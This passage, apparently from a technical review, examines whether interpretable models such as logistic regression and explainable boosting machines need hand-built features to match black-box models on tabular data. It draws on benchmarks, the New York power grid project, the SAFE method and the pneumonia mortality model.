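Heaton did not include a linear model, but differences and counts are weighted sums, so linear regression would have learned both perfectly. For counts, this simplest of transparent models needs less feature engineering than a random forest. Heaton argues that a single tree would need a branch for every combination of the 50 answers. That is right for one tree, but boosting adds trees together, and 50 one-question trees can produce the exact count. His boosted model had 100 trees and added only 5% of each tree's correction, so it may have stopped too early.

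Heaton's pass mark, an error below 0.05, is also a problem because he applied it to outcomes on very different scales. A ratio of differences grows without limit as its denominator approaches zero, which makes so small an error practically impossible. The tenth formula, 1/(5x + 8x²), never exceeds 0.08 on his data, so a model that always predicted the same small number would pass. Heaton also spent little time on tuning and kept the best of five runs. The experiment shows that different models do badly on different formulas, but it is weak evidence about which formulas a well-trained model cannot learn.

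*TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) used a data set about a balance scale, where the answer depends on whether x₁x₂ is greater than x₃x₄. Boosted trees did poorly compared with neural models on this and two other data sets with arithmetic structure. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it has to approximate a smooth boundary with many small steps. Adding products and ratios of the columns helped the trees most, but it also helped a modern neural network and TabPFN-2.5 on some of the data. A logistic regression could handle the balance scale if given the logarithms of the four columns, because the left side is heavier exactly when log x₁ + log x₂ − log x₃ − log x₄ is positive.

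Large categories were difficult too. On artificial tables of 1,000 rows, none of the models Tschalzev and colleagues tested learned without help to compare a number with the average for its group, such as a borrower's income with the average for their occupation.

The newest tabular foundation models need less feature engineering. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied up to 26 standard transformations to 13 small data sets and compared successive versions of TabPFN and TabICL. They picked the transformation for each data set after seeing which one helped most, which overstates the benefit of feature engineering. On tasks that predict a number, the median error reduction was 2.06% for TabPFN version 2 and 0.19% for version 3. The benefit declined similarly for classification.

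On a data set about the noise of aircraft wing sections, the features that TabPrep generates cut the typical error of TabPFN-2.5 from 1.13 to 1.03. They did not help version 3, which had an error of 1.01 without them and 1.02 with them. Banding helped the logistic regression on age, but it made version 3 worse, because a model that can already fit a smooth curve only loses information when measurements are grouped into bands. Using bands of equal width lowered the share of variation that version 3 explained from 98% to 74%.

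### Logistic regression on raw columns

If logistic regression depends on prepared features, it should do badly on some unprepared tables and well on others. The comparison in Elhadri and colleagues' paper fits this prediction. The paper reports *macro F1*, a score from 0 to 1. F1 for a class combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model identifies. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

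| Data set | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression scores within 0.04 of XGBoost on the first three data sets, but only about half as much on Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land. The decision tree recovers most of the difference on Churn, Covertype and Car, which suggests that logistic regression was missing thresholds and interactions that a single tree can express. However, these trees may be too large to check, since the search allowed them to be up to 20 splits deep.

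Elhadri and colleagues did some processing on the "raw" features. They scaled the numbers to a common range, gave each level of an unordered category its own column and turned ordered categories into single numbers. Turning ordered categories into single numbers probably explains much of the poor result on Car, where the columns are grades such as low, medium and high. With one number per column, logistic regression must treat the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high. Separate columns for the levels would remove that restriction and leave the model almost as easy to read. They also tuned four settings of XGBoost but only the number of training steps for logistic regression. Neither the encoding nor the difference in tuning is likely to account for a gap as large as the one on Covertype.

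### Whether expert features close the gap

If the gap comes from missing features, it should shrink once experts supply them. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) rebuilt expert solutions to ten competitions on Kaggle, a site where companies post data and offer prizes for the best predictions. They trained three boosting programs and four neural networks on each data set, once with minimal standard preparation and once with the experts' features. They submitted the predictions to Kaggle, which scored them against hidden outcomes.

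The expert features improved every model on average, and by more than tuning did. They also changed the models' ranking considerably and narrowed the differences between them. On a set of insurance claims from BNP Paribas Cardif, XGBoost rose from the 40th percentile of the leaderboard to the 99th when the experts replaced each category with the average outcome of its members, a technique closely related to weight of evidence. CatBoost, another boosting program, was at the top with or without the expert features because it already computes such averages internally. Some of its apparent superiority in earlier comparisons therefore came from built-in feature engineering.

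These percentiles exaggerate the practical differences, since hundreds of nearly identical entries can separate two models whose errors barely differ. Without repeated runs, it is also unclear how much of a small difference is chance. More importantly here, the study contains no glass-box model, so it shows only that features reduce the differences among black boxes. The experts had also chosen their features for boosted trees and networks. They often combined several columns and rarely transformed a single one, presumably because trees find thresholds anyway. A logistic regression would have needed both kinds of feature.

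*TabPrep* evaluates a linear model on 51 data sets. Tschalzev and colleagues found that, with automatically generated features, it competes with random forests that have had only minimal preparation. But the same features lift boosted trees almost to the level of foundation models, so a gap remains between simple and complex models when both use them. The linear model may have up to 2,000 input columns, many of them products and ratios of other columns, which is far too many for a loan officer to follow.

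Credit scoring offers a more favourable case. On one realistic credit data set, Sudjianto and Burakov compared logistic regression on yes–no bands, logistic regression on weights of evidence, and a constrained XGBoost model. All three had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.84. They conclude that good bands matter more than the method that uses them. However, an unconstrained XGBoost model might have found interactions that the bands leave out.

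### When the raw columns are enough

Transparent models usually need more feature engineering, but in some tables the recorded columns are already meaningful and their effects nearly add up. If each late payment multiplies the odds of default by the same amount, for example, logistic regression can model the raw count correctly, and grouping the counts into bands would only discard information.

The columns are often ready to use because somebody worked on them before the data set was published. Spambase records features such as how often a particular word occurs and the length of the longest run of capital letters, not the emails themselves, so its makers had done the feature engineering before anyone fitted a model. In Credit-g, the German loan data that Szepannek uses, 13 of the 20 predictors are categories, including how long the applicant has been in the present job, which the makers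 had already divided into bands. The near-ties on these two data sets are fair comparisons of the algorithms, but they don't show that logistic regression can do without prepared inputs.

Rudin makes a similar qualification when she writes that simple and complex models often perform alike, after preprocessing, on structured data with meaningful features. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reworking the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate final models were sparse ones built on features from that process.

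Photographs and sound recordings are at the other extreme, and Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters there. A pixel means almost nothing by itself. A logistic regression on raw pixels would give each position a fixed weight, even though a dog can appear anywhere in the picture.

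## What hand-built features cost

Gosiewska and colleagues count the time spent on feature engineering as a disadvantage of readable models. The often-repeated claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data is poorly sourced.

### The 80% figure

*Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (Dodds, 2020) traces the 80% claim through its citations. An IBM marketing page cited a 2018 Harvard Business Review blog post, which cited a 2017 IBM blog, which cited a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold a data-enrichment service. In CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016), which surveyed about 80 people, 60% of respondents said that cleaning and organising data took up more of their time than anything else, and 19% said the same of collecting it. These figures add up to 79% of respondents, not 79% of their time. Someone who spends 30% of the week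 cleaning data and less on every other task is counted in the 60%. Forbes nevertheless reported, in a passage that Guess quotes on Dataversity, that data scientists spend 60% of their time cleaning data and 19% collecting it.

CrowdFlower attributed the "up to 80%" figure to the New York Times, which in 2014 had given a range of 50 to 80 percent based on interviews and expert estimates. Surveys that asked directly about hours produced lower figures. Dodds cites a 2018 Kaggle survey in which cleaning took 15% of a typical project and gathering data about 11%. The software company Anaconda reported 45% for loading and cleaning in its *2020 State of Data Science* (2020) and about 38% for preparation and cleaning in its *2022 State of Data Science* (2022). Nearly 3,500 people answered the 2022 survey, but they included students, and according to InfoQ's *Anaconda Publishes 2022 State of Data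 Science Report* (2022), Anaconda recruited them through social media and its own website.

Even a reliable figure for data preparation would be little help in estimating the time spent on feature engineering. CrowdFlower's survey has no category for it, and the other surveys' figures combine all the work done before modelling. *Interpretable Feature Engineering for Structured Data* (Bouadi, 2024) applies "up to 80%" to feature engineering, citing Anaconda's 2023 report, but that is hard to reconcile with 38% for all data preparation a year earlier. A test of the labour claim would compare the hours a team needs to build a good scorecard with the hours it needs to build a good boosted model for the same problem, and none of these figures provides that comparison.

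*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) shows how the time is spent on one project, which Rudin later used in her argument against black boxes. To predict which of the power company Con Edison's manholes would catch fire or explode, the team had to know which cables ran into which manholes. The cable records came from the accounting department, and only about half could be matched to the list of manholes by identifier. The team standardised the spelling and allowed for clerks who had entered the code of a neighbouring block. When it could place only one end of a cable, it picked the nearest of the possible manholes for the other end, because main cables have a limited length. These steps raised the share of matched cables to about three-quarters. About 5% of the matched cables then turned out to be impossibly long, which exposed more mistakes.

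This took a lot of knowledge about New York's cables, and it would have taken just as much for a neural network as for a linear model. The extra work for a readable model starts once the table is clean, when somebody has to find the right bands, ratios and interactions.

### Too many candidates

A table with 50 columns has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of columns. An analyst can add, subtract or multiply each pair, or divide it in either direction, which makes 6,125 possible features. Bouadi gives a general count. If *p* is the number of columns and *tᵢ* the number of available functions that take *i* inputs, then

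number of candidates = *p* × *t₁* + *p*(*p* − 1) × *t₂* + *p*(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2) × *t₃* + …

Counting each order of the input columns separately treats x/y and y/x as different features, which is correct, but it also counts x + y twice. With 50 columns and five functions each of one, two and three inputs, this gives 600,500 candidate features. Grouping values into bands multiplies the choices again, since a single column with 20 distinct values can be cut into three bands in 171 ways.

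A computer can try all the pairs. Analysts usually score each candidate by *cross-validation*. They split the training data into, say, five parts, fit the model with the new feature on four of them, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Scoring 6,125 candidates this way takes 30,625 fits, or about eight and a half hours at one second per fit. Combining the new features with one another in the same five ways would then take about 15 years.

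Expertise is valuable here mostly because it shortens the search. A loan officer immediately suggests debt divided by income and never considers debt multiplied by age. But she also won't suggest a useful combination that nobody in the trade has thought of.

### Lucky features and leaks

Trying thousands of features on the same data also produces false discoveries. Suppose none of the 6,125 candidates is related to default, and the bank tests them all on its 10,000 loans, 480 of which defaulted. A single useless feature will usually have an AUC within 0.014 of 0.5. If the candidates are independent of one another, the best of them will reach about 0.55 by chance. That is higher than the 0.52 the bank got from a straight line in age, which reflects a real pattern. With only 1,000 loans and 48 defaults, the best useless feature would reach about 0.67, higher than the 0.62 from the well-chosen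 age bands. Real candidates overlap because they share columns, which lowers these chance figures somewhat.

Cross-validation catches a model that has memorised its training rows, but it doesn't correct for an analyst picking the luckiest of thousands of scores. To correct for that, the analyst needs to keep a test set out of the search and use it only once, at the end. This is difficult for people who build features by hand, because they naturally check whether each new idea helped. The finished scorecard may have eight sensible-looking features and no record of the 500 that the analyst threw away. Boosted trees also search through thousands of splits, but they do so during training, so held-back rows give a fair test of the whole search.

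A feature can also *leak* the outcome by including information that nobody will have when the prediction is due. The number of calls from the bank's collections department would predict default almost perfectly in a table of old loans but be useless for new applicants. Other leaks are harder to see. If the bank replaces each occupation with that occupation's default rate, and the table has only one beekeeper, the beekeeper's rate is just whether that person defaulted. Weights of evidence leak in the same way when an analyst computes them on the whole table, including the test rows.

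Equipment records contain many details that can mislead a model. When a joint in one of New York's main supply cables (feeders) fails, Con Edison replaces it, so today's records list new joints where old ones failed. A model trained on those records could treat new joints as a cause of failures. The error would be hard to spot because recently repaired feeders really do fail more often for about six weeks, as Rudin and colleagues found. They needed the state of each feeder at the time of each past failure, which was difficult to reconstruct. They advise power companies to record a part's properties before replacing it.

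Black-box models use leaked information at least as readily as simple models do. With a scorecard, there is a fair chance that someone will notice the enormous weight on a leaked feature such as calls from collections.

### Keeping the features running

Once a model is in use, the code and data source behind every feature have to keep working. Con Edison's feeder model went live in July 2008, and the system refitted it every four hours. The team computed about 300 features from equipment records and three real-time feeds. Some sensors took hundreds of readings a second, while weather data arrived a few times a day, and the code had to summarize all of it as maxima and averages over suitable periods.

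One of the feeds, "load pocket weight," was itself a hand-built score. Experts designed it to measure how much trouble an area has getting power to its customers, based on open switches, transformers that have stopped reporting and other signs. If Con Edison had changed how it weighted those signs, every feature computed from the score would have changed meaning without producing an error message.

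A boosted model that used the same feeds would have the same problem. The bank or the power company would avoid only the extra code for bands, ratios and the like. A readable model may also need far fewer inputs, as the three-rule list for Broward County does compared with COMPAS.

### Simple models with unreadable inputs

Feature engineering meant to keep a model interpretable can also make it harder to interpret. A loan officer can make sense of a weight of 0.7 on late payments, but not of the same weight on the logarithm of debt times age divided by income.

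This happens easily when a computer searches for features without a size limit. In *genetic programming*, a program starts with random formulas, keeps those that help the model most, swaps and alters their parts, and repeats this for many generations. Virgolin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2020), in *On explaining machine learning models by evolving crucial and compact features*, note that the formulas in an earlier study typically had more than 75 elements, counting each column, constant and operation. They instead kept the formulas small and did not let new features build on earlier ones. Across 21 data sets, they found that two compact features could rival the full set of original columns.

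Virgolin and colleagues highlight a data set about yachts with six columns. A support vector machine, normally a black box, explained 85% of the variation in the outcome using all six. With two evolved features it explained 98%, and because there were only two, they could draw the entire model as a surface on a single chart. So good features can make even an opaque kind of model readable. The features themselves are built from the prismatic coefficient, which describes the shape of a hull, and the Froude number, which relates its speed to its length. A naval architect will understand both, but most yacht owners won't, so whether the features are readable depends on the reader.

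Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked volunteers to rate how well they understood the features in two data sets, one for predicting whether phone customers will cancel their contracts and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. For each data set, the researchers took the ten most predictive features, kept the five that people understood best, and compared models using those five with models using the five most predictive. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the two classes. Guessing gives 50%.

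| Data set and model | Five most predictive | Five best understood of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Choosing readable inputs lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. It raised ratings of understanding by only about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The ratings came from 54 people, who were not required to belong to the group the explanations were for. Rossberg and colleagues did not check whether anybody understood the resulting explanations better. Each accuracy figure also comes from a single split of the data, so the smaller differences may be noise.

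People rated "hearing (left)" as the hardest medical column, harder even than the liver enzymes. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what scale it used, which a line of documentation would fix. Routine data preparation also caused problems. The type of contract was split into yes–no columns, so the explanations described a customer's contract as "not One year" instead of naming its type.

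### Whether the work is wasted

The discussion so far has treated feature engineering as extra work done to get a readable model, but Rudin sees it as part of finding out what the data mean, which is necessary with any model. Dodds says much the same about data cleaning, describing data as the medium in which data scientists work and arguing that time spent transforming and exploring them leads to better insights.

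In their 2012 account of the New York project, Rudin and colleagues write that any reasonable algorithm will do well if the features and labels are well made, and that none will if they are bad. The 15% of feeders that the model ranked as most at risk accounted for fewer than 30% of feeder failures in 2005 and over 60% in 2008. In the Bronx, the top tenth of the ranked list of manholes contained 8 of the 18 that had a serious event in 2009. Before the project, many of Con Edison's engineers had thought such events unpredictable.

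The work also revealed things about the data that the accuracy score would not have shown. The dispatchers' free-text notes were a much more reliable guide to how serious an incident was than the official trouble code. A few failures wrongly attached to a feeder could push it to the top of the ranking, and the team found such errors by studying the top cases one at a time. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the repair of such faults among the reasons why readable models can be harder to build and slower to deploy. On that view, some of the time attributed to building a readable model is spent repairing data, and a team with a black box saves that time only by leaving the faults in place.

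That is persuasive evidence for cleaning and joining records, but weaker evidence on the choice of model. Rudin states that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data but gives no table of the ones she compared, and the improvement from 2005 to 2008 could reflect other changes to the system as well as better features. The feeder model was also harder to read than a scorecard. It was a weighted sum, but with about 300 features available, the team explained it by adding up the weights within broad categories such as power quality and outage history.

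New York's records were also exceptionally messy. A bank that already has a clean table of loans has less to discover, so the hours it spends looking for bands and interactions are closer to wasted. Rudin and colleagues thought it possible that, as companies automate data collection, results would depend less on processing the data, and algorithms designed for ranking would then have a substantial advantage.

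## Getting the features from a machine

A bank with a clean table of loans still needs somebody to choose the age bands, merge the occupations and notice that a large debt is riskier at a low income. Computers can do much of this work. One method copies the bands from a trained black-box model. Another fits a model that learns curves instead of using bands. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to suggest new columns based on the names of the existing ones.

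### Copying the bands from a black box

SAFE is short for "surrogate assisted feature extraction". Gosiewska and colleagues argue that black boxes are often accurate because they have found a good way to represent the data, and that a simpler model can borrow it. Elsewhere, a "surrogate" usually means a simple model that imitates a black box, but in SAFE the surrogate is the black box itself. To build a logistic regression for the bank, an analyst would follow these steps:

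1. Fit an accurate black box, such as boosted trees, to the past loans.
2. For each numeric feature, compute the curve that a partial dependence plot shows, called the feature's *partial dependence profile*.
3. Cut the feature into bands at the points where the profile moves to a new level. A penalty for each extra cut keeps the number of bands down.
4. For each categorical feature, such as occupation, compute the average prediction at every level and merge the levels whose averages are close.
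5. Turn the bands and merged groups into yes–no columns, fit a logistic regression to them, and discard the black box.

The profile of a feature at a value *v* is

profile(*v*) = (1/*n*) × [ *f*(*v*, rest of row 1) + *f*(*v*, rest of row 2) + … + *f*(*v*, rest of row *n*) ]

where *f* is the black box and *n* is the number of rows. For age 25, the computer sets the age of all 10,000 borrowers to 25, leaves their other columns alone, and averages the 10,000 predictions. It then does the same for age 26, and so on. This has an advantage over simply comparing default rates by age. If young borrowers also tend to have more debt, their default rate reflects both facts, whereas the profile uses the same mix of debts at every age. The drawback is that some of the altered rows describe impossible people, such as a 25-year-old who has been in the same job for thirty years, and the black box has never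 seen anyone like them.

On Gosiewska and colleagues' artificial data set, SAFE's features raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 73.6% to 97.6%, but the data suited the method almost perfectly. The outcome depended on a numeric column through a step function with jumps at −3 and 2.5, and on a category whose forty levels formed three groups. SAFE cut the numeric column into three bands and nearly recovered the three groups. The logistic regression did better than the surrogate used to derive its features, an XGBoost model with an accuracy of 96.0%. This can happen because logistic regression has far fewer numbers to estimate and therefore picks up less noise. But the data set has only 500 rows, and if a quarter of them served as the test set, the two models' scores differ by only two cases.

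They also tried SAFE on six classification data sets, with two kinds of glass box and two measures of performance. The new features improved the glass box in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and in 14 of them the glass box with these features beat XGBoost. These numbers are too favourable because, for each surrogate, Gosiewska and colleagues tried 25 penalties and kept the one that gave the glass box its best score on the test data.

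### Thirty data sets

Gosiewska and Biecek ran a much better test in 2020. They used 30 data sets, split each one ten times, and set the penalty with a formula that doesn't use the test data. The table shows the average AUC on seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Surrogate | Plain logistic regression | Surrogate's own AUC | Logistic regression after SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme | tuned boosting | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
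| Electricity | tuned boosting | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| EEG eye state | tuned boosting | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Credit-g | tuned boosting | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Scene | tuned boosting | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Tic-tac-toe | tuned boosting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Monks-problems-1 | support vector machine | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

On the first three, SAFE recovers most of what plain logistic regression was missing, but the full results are less encouraging. With tuned boosting as the surrogate, SAFE's regression had a higher AUC than plain logistic regression on nine data sets, the same on six, and a lower AUC on 15. It came within 0.02 of the surrogate's AUC on 20, but plain logistic regression did at least as well as SAFE on 15 of those 20.

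Gosiewska and Biecek report no significant difference between the surrogates and the refined models, with a p-value of 0.119 for tuned boosting. A non-significant result wouldn't show that the two are equal, and their rank-sum test was a poor choice. It treats the two sets of scores as unrelated groups, so the large differences between easy and hard data sets obscure the differences between models. When the two models are compared on each data set, with scores rounded to two decimals, SAFE's regression did worse than tuned boosting 22 times, tied eight times and never did better. If each model were equally likely to do better, 22 results in the same direction would happen about once in two million tries. *Simpler is better* (2021), the journal version, still concludes that one can "very often" simplify complex models without compromising their performance.

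One reason SAFE fails is that it looks at one feature at a time. In monks-problems-1, an artificial puzzle, the answer is yes if two features have the same value or if a third feature has a particular value. The support vector machine learned this rule perfectly, but looking at each feature separately doesn't show whether two of them match. In the balanced version of the two-currency example, the average prediction is 6% whichever currency borrowers earn in, so the profile is flat and SAFE finds no place to cut it.

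On the electricity data, SAFE's cuts were probably too coarse. A boosted curve can have hundreds of small steps, and SAFE keeps only a few. Lost interactions can't explain the result, because the boosted surrogates used trees with only one split and so contained no interactions. On tic-tac-toe, the method discarded information that plain logistic regression had used to get a perfect score. Each square holds an x, an o or nothing, so merging any two of these levels could seriously reduce accuracy. The drop on the scene data may have a related cause, since a weak but useful feature has a nearly flat profile and may get no cuts.

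When SAFE works, it produces a model that is easy to read. On one split of the Credit-g data, the refined regression had 25 parameters instead of 49 and an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.78. Compared with loans shorter than 12 months, loans of 12 to 30 months have 1.8 times the odds of being a bad risk, and loans of more than 30 months have three times the odds. Applicants with no earlier credit, or with all of it paid back, have 2.6 times the odds of other applicants. This last result is surprising, and a lender would want to know how the bank had chosen the cases in its records.

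Because each tree had only one split, the boosted "black boxes" that Gosiewska and Biecek simplified were already GAMs. They counted four parameters per tree, or up to 4,000 for a model of 1,000 trees, but they could have drawn the same model as a set of curves without losing accuracy.

Useful cuts can also come straight from the data. *FlagGAM*, a method by Zhao and Welsch (2026), finds values of a feature above or below which the outcome is unusually common, and keeps at most one high and one low cut for each numeric feature. In records of patients with a liver disease, one such cut was a bilirubin level of 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients at or above it, 58% were in the final stage, compared with 35% of all patients. On six data sets, a regression on such cuts had an AUC between 0.003 and 0.017 higher than plain logistic regression. Three of those data sets are also in the SAFE benchmark, and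 SAFE with tuned boosting did not improve on plain regression on any of them. Data preparation differed between the two papers, but these results give little sign that finding bands requires a black box.

### Learning the curves directly

An explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each feature without a surrogate or bands chosen by an analyst. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*. The program first sorts each numeric feature into narrow bins of about the same number of rows and sets every feature's curve to zero. It then grows a small tree that uses only the first feature to predict the current errors, multiplies the tree's output by a small number such as 0.01, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each remaining feature in turn, always predicting the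 errors that are left, and repeats the whole cycle hundreds of times.

In the bank's table, 4.8% of all borrowers defaulted. The rate was 3.2 percentage points above this average for borrowers under 30, 1.8 points below it for the middle group, and 2.2 points above it for those aged 60 and over. The first tree on age would fit these differences by moving the curve slightly up for the youngest and oldest groups and slightly down for the middle one. The next tree on age would do the same with the slightly smaller errors that remained. If age were the only feature, the curve would settle at about 0.55, −0.49 and 0.40 for the three groups, measured from the log-odds for all borrowers. These are the scorecard's weights of evidence with their signs reversed. The program produces the numbers an analyst would have calculated by hand, and it also finds the age bands.

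Taking the features in turn helps when they overlap. Ordinary boosting picks whichever feature helps most at each step, so if age and years in the current job carry similar information, one of them can get nearly all the credit. According to *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM under that name, the small steps make the order of the features irrelevant, and taking them in turn reduces the effects of overlap. The program also repeats the training on different samples of the rows and averages the curves. The spread between the repetitions gives each curve a rough margin of error.

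In their experiments, Nori and colleagues trained a privacy-protecting variant of the EBM for 300 rounds. With 14 features, that makes 4,200 trees, which combine into 14 curves, one per feature.

The program learns the curves first and then looks for interactions. An algorithm called FAST uses the remaining errors to rank every pair of features. For each pair, it splits each feature at one point, making four cells, and measures how much the error would fall if each cell had its own average. This works for the currency example, where the curves alone predict 6% for everybody, but the actual rate is four points lower in two of the cells and four points higher in the other two. The program adds the top-ranked pairs to the model and learns a two-way grid for each, which a reader sees as a heat map.

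This takes very little human work. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) report in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that an explainable boosting machine with default settings took about four minutes to train on the Adult census data and had an AUC of 0.929. An automatic search for better settings left the AUC at 0.929.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known use of such a model grew out of a problem in a large American project from the mid-1990s. The project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.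 A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone can find the weight on asthma and change it.

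Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The data set has 46 features and covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They fitted boosted curves for all 46 features and added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than those of a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843).

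The new model also predicted a lower risk for asthmatics. It did the same for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may get care sooner and get more of it. An abstract for a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

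A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Each term averages zero over the patients, so removing one doesn't shift the overall level of predicted risk. But setting the term to zero treats asthmatics like everyone else, when their risk without hospital care is much higher. The records can't show how much higher because the hospitals treated these patients aggressively, so doctors have to use medical judgement to decide how high the term should be.

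Whether the original curve is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unedited version is a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care. It needs editing only if someone will use it to choose treatments.

The heart rate curve has a strange shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients. The age curve is flat up to 50 and then climbs until about 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump reflects retirement, which might change people's activity or insurance, and whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They think an apparent drop in risk after 100 is probably noise, because so few patients were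 that old.

The study also includes a rare direct comparison between hand-made and learned features. Medical experts on the original project had divided every continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age alone. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01. That is a small difference on a test set with fewer than 500 deaths, but it suggests that the experts' ranges were unnecessary for this kind of model.

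People can still miss faults in a readable model. The asthma pattern stood out because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. A misleading curve that looked plausible would probably have stayed in the model. Size also makes faults harder to find. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456 terms. They recommend sorting the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk and looking at those near the top. This explains a single prediction well, but a dangerous curve could go unnoticed among thousands of others.

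### Borrowing interactions from stronger models

FAST scores only pairs of features, using four averages for each pair. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a tabular foundation model to choose the interactions instead. Their method, TabDistill, gives the data to TabPFN, then masks different combinations of features in a row and records how the prediction changes. If the effect of masking debt and income together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the two features interact. TabDistill looks for interactions among up to three features, counts how often each one appears across the rows, and passes the most frequent to an EBM, which learns a term for each.

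Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were versions of their own method. When the EBM could have only one interaction, TabDistill's average rank on tasks that predict a number was 1.82, against 3.56 for FAST. On classification tasks ranked by AUC, TabDistill led with one interaction (2.80 against 4.05) but fell slightly behind FAST with five or six. Average ranks don't show how much the methods differ in accuracy, since a method can rank first by a negligible margin.

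In data on used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found a three-way interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, because the prices of sport versions follow a different geographical pattern. FAST can't find this interaction, but it is also harder to interpret because it doesn't fit on a single heat map.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents models made entirely of curves, called CALMs. One feature can have several curves, each for a different condition. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting time, and another for days off, with a broad hump around midday. At 8 a.m. the model adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The structure again comes from a black box, in this case an XGBoost model. The program checks where each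 feature's effect in that model varies from row to row, and searches for simple conditions under which it varies less. It then fits the curves to the real outcomes, not to the black box's predictions.

On the data sets where XGBoost was more accurate than a plain GAM, CALMs closed a median of 37% of the gap for numeric outcomes and 31% for classification. They needed about eight extra curves on average. An EBM with pairs was clearly more accurate than the CALM on 11 of the 24 data sets in the study and clearly less accurate on only one.

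The paper's case for CALMs therefore depends on whether they are easier to read. In a small online study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals. They got 54% right using a CALM's curves and 34% using an EBM-style model's curve and heat maps. The study didn't balance the order of the two displays, so practice may account for some of the difference. More worrying, people often misread both kinds of model. Even the participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, more than half of the group, answered only 31% of the questions correctly with the heat maps.

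In *BAM*, Koike (2026) similarly argues that the heat maps in EBMs are often too irregular to check against what experts know. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) also warns that an expert may be unable to justify what an EBM has learned. Koike therefore allows each pair of features only one smooth hill or valley. With 15 such pairs, the model's typical error on bicycle rentals was 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with them. It beat the EBM without pairs on only one of five other data sets. A much simpler form of interaction can therefore keep a large part of the benefit, at least on data where interactions matter a great deal.

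### Asking a language model

None of these methods uses the meaning of the columns. A loan officer uses it when she suggests dividing debt by income, and a language model often can too. Given columns called "monthly debt" and "annual income", it can suggest dividing the income by twelve before taking the ratio.

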